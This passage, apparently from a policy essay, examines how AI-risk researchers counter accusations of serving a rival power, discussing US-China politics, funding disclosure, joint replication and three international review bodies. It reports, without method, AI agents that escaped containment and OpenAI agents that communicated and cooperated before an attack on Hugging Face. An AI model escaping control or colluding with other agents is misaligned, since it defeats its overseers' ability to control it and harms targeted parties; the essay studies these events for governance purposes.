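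The escapes also drew criticism from people who are hard to portray as friends of Beijing. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained to Reuters of "too cozy a relationship between the companies and the staff" in the White House, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, made a similar complaint. Reuters noted that technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied fund. Bannon's support may help researchers more than another Democrat's would, because it makes concern about AI harder to call a left-wing or foreign cause.

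None of this ended the accusations. In June and July they mostly concerned data centres, but by mid-September Trump was also attacking people who say that AI will destroy the world. This escalation followed the escapes, but it also followed Amodei's call for a slowdown and came as the midterm elections approached. Trump's posts responded to the debate over data centres and a slowdown, and might have been much the same if no agent had escaped.

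Official concern in China dates from at least 2024, so the escapes cannot explain it, but they gave the September framework new examples.

Votes at the United Nations are also an unreliable measure. In February the General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in late November a committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The difference doesn't show that the escapes cost the panel support, because the two votes were on different texts, and Russia had proposed the second, which gave many European governments a reason to be wary. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), prepared for a meeting on 23 July, shows that relations over AI were already poor before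 the disclosures.

The laboratories changed faster than the politicians. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, says they moved quickly to lock down their systems, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. The companies also still partly controlled what evidence became public. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the public learned only in August that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and cooperating before the attack. Still, Hugging Face is a separate company and should have its own records of the intrusion. An investigator could compare these with OpenAI's account, which is impossible for an experiment run entirely inside one laboratory.

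### Funding, co-authors and repetition

Researchers can answer the claim that a rival directs them by publishing who funds their work and what the funders may decide. This makes a false accusation easier to refute, but there is little evidence that it stops accusers. Everyone knew that Eaton's money was American, and the Senate staff still counted it against Pugwash. Senator Cruz used GovAI's known links with official bodies as grounds for suspicion. Disclosure may also frighten donors away and give hostile politicians a list of people to question, which is why Pauling refused to name his helpers. Disclosure is probably still worthwhile for institutions, because a concealed foreign grant would do far more harm if discovered than an open one.

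Joint papers by American and Chinese scientists help answer a different accusation, that only one side takes the danger seriously. A Chinese co-author's report that a Chinese model evaded its controls is good evidence of concern in China, though not of what the Chinese government will do about it. The best precedent is Golitsyn and MacCracken's joint work on nuclear winter. But they worked together after the theory had become respectable in both countries, so their cooperation may have been more a result of its acceptance than a cause. Joint work can also lead to accusations of leaking information. An American may have to explain meetings with a state employee, and a Chinese scientist may lose permission to travel. The scientists would bear most of this burden, while both countries would benefit.

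Reproducing a finding in both countries is the best answer to the claim that a rival invented it, and makes the rival's promotion of it matter much less. The two laboratories need to design their tests separately. Suppose each has a 10% chance of wrongly confirming a finding. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If they use the same test software, and a flaw in it accounts for half of each laboratory's chance of error, both will be wrong about 5% of the time. The Soviet nuclear winter simulations had this weakness because they used American estimates of smoke.

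There is no well-known case of American and Chinese laboratories working together to repeat a loss-of-control experiment. They could do so now with open models, but it would take computing time and set back some scientists' careers, since repeating someone else's work rarely earns much credit. For the strongest closed models, companies would have to give outsiders secure access, and American officials would probably forbid them to give it to Chinese laboratories.

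### Three multinational bodies

An international body can answer the charge that a rival power directs its work if no single government chooses its members or approves its findings. Three bodies that now review research on AI risks roughly meet this condition.

| Body | Role of governments | Control of the text | American government's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 29 nations, including China, and three international organisations nominated advisers | Independent experts | Did not back the 2026 edition |
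| Singapore Consensus | Singapore organises it, and several countries' official institutes send staff | Writers who revise drafts after comments from participants | No federal body among the contributors |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly appoints 40 members | The members themselves | Voted against the appointments |

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over its content. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that does not report new findings, had contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and the leading American companies. Their participation is better evidence of contact between competitors than the 2023 Geneva talks, which the large Chinese companies did not attend.

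The UN panel has the widest political support and the most elaborate protection from government influence. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the United Nations does not review or approve their findings. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a former negotiator for developing countries recalls that those countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, which richer countries fiercely opposed. The United States, whose companies hold most of the evidence, rejected the panel despite its independence, calling it an overreach and telling the United Nations not to "regulate or stifle" technologies of strategic importance.

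The panel's membership drew other objections. Four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. Ukraine complained that the Russian nominee had close links with state institutions, including a leading state bank. China asked the panel to make capacity-building (helping poorer countries use and govern AI) a core issue. The request is reasonable from countries that have few AI experts, but it would leave the panel less time to consider loss of control.

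Support from a rival government can also hurt a research effort. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that the draft resolution Russia put forward in November backed the panel's work. Russia's endorsement has no bearing on whether the panel's findings are correct, but an American critic can now describe the panel as a project that Moscow and Beijing both like.

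The panel assessed the Hugging Face incident about two months after the disclosure, while the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a cycle of reports. It moved this quickly by issuing a thematic brief, which gets less scientific scrutiny than an annual report. The panel reviews only existing research on non-military AI, so it cannot demand a company's records or examine an army's systems.

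The opinions of these three bodies are not independent. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee, and many of the Singapore document's proposals come from his report. Some of that document's organisers and writers came from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The agreement will reassure readers who already trust these people, but those who suspect a campaign will notice the same names. The bodies would be more persuasive to sceptics if more of their authors had publicly doubted that loss of control is likely.

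A literature review cannot show whether a rival is slowing down as it claims. The Singapore document therefore recommends research on devices built into computer hardware that could let a company or a state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. If they worked, such devices would be a more direct answer to the charge of one-sided restraint than any statement by scientists. But they still need research, and both governments would have to trust the chipmakers.
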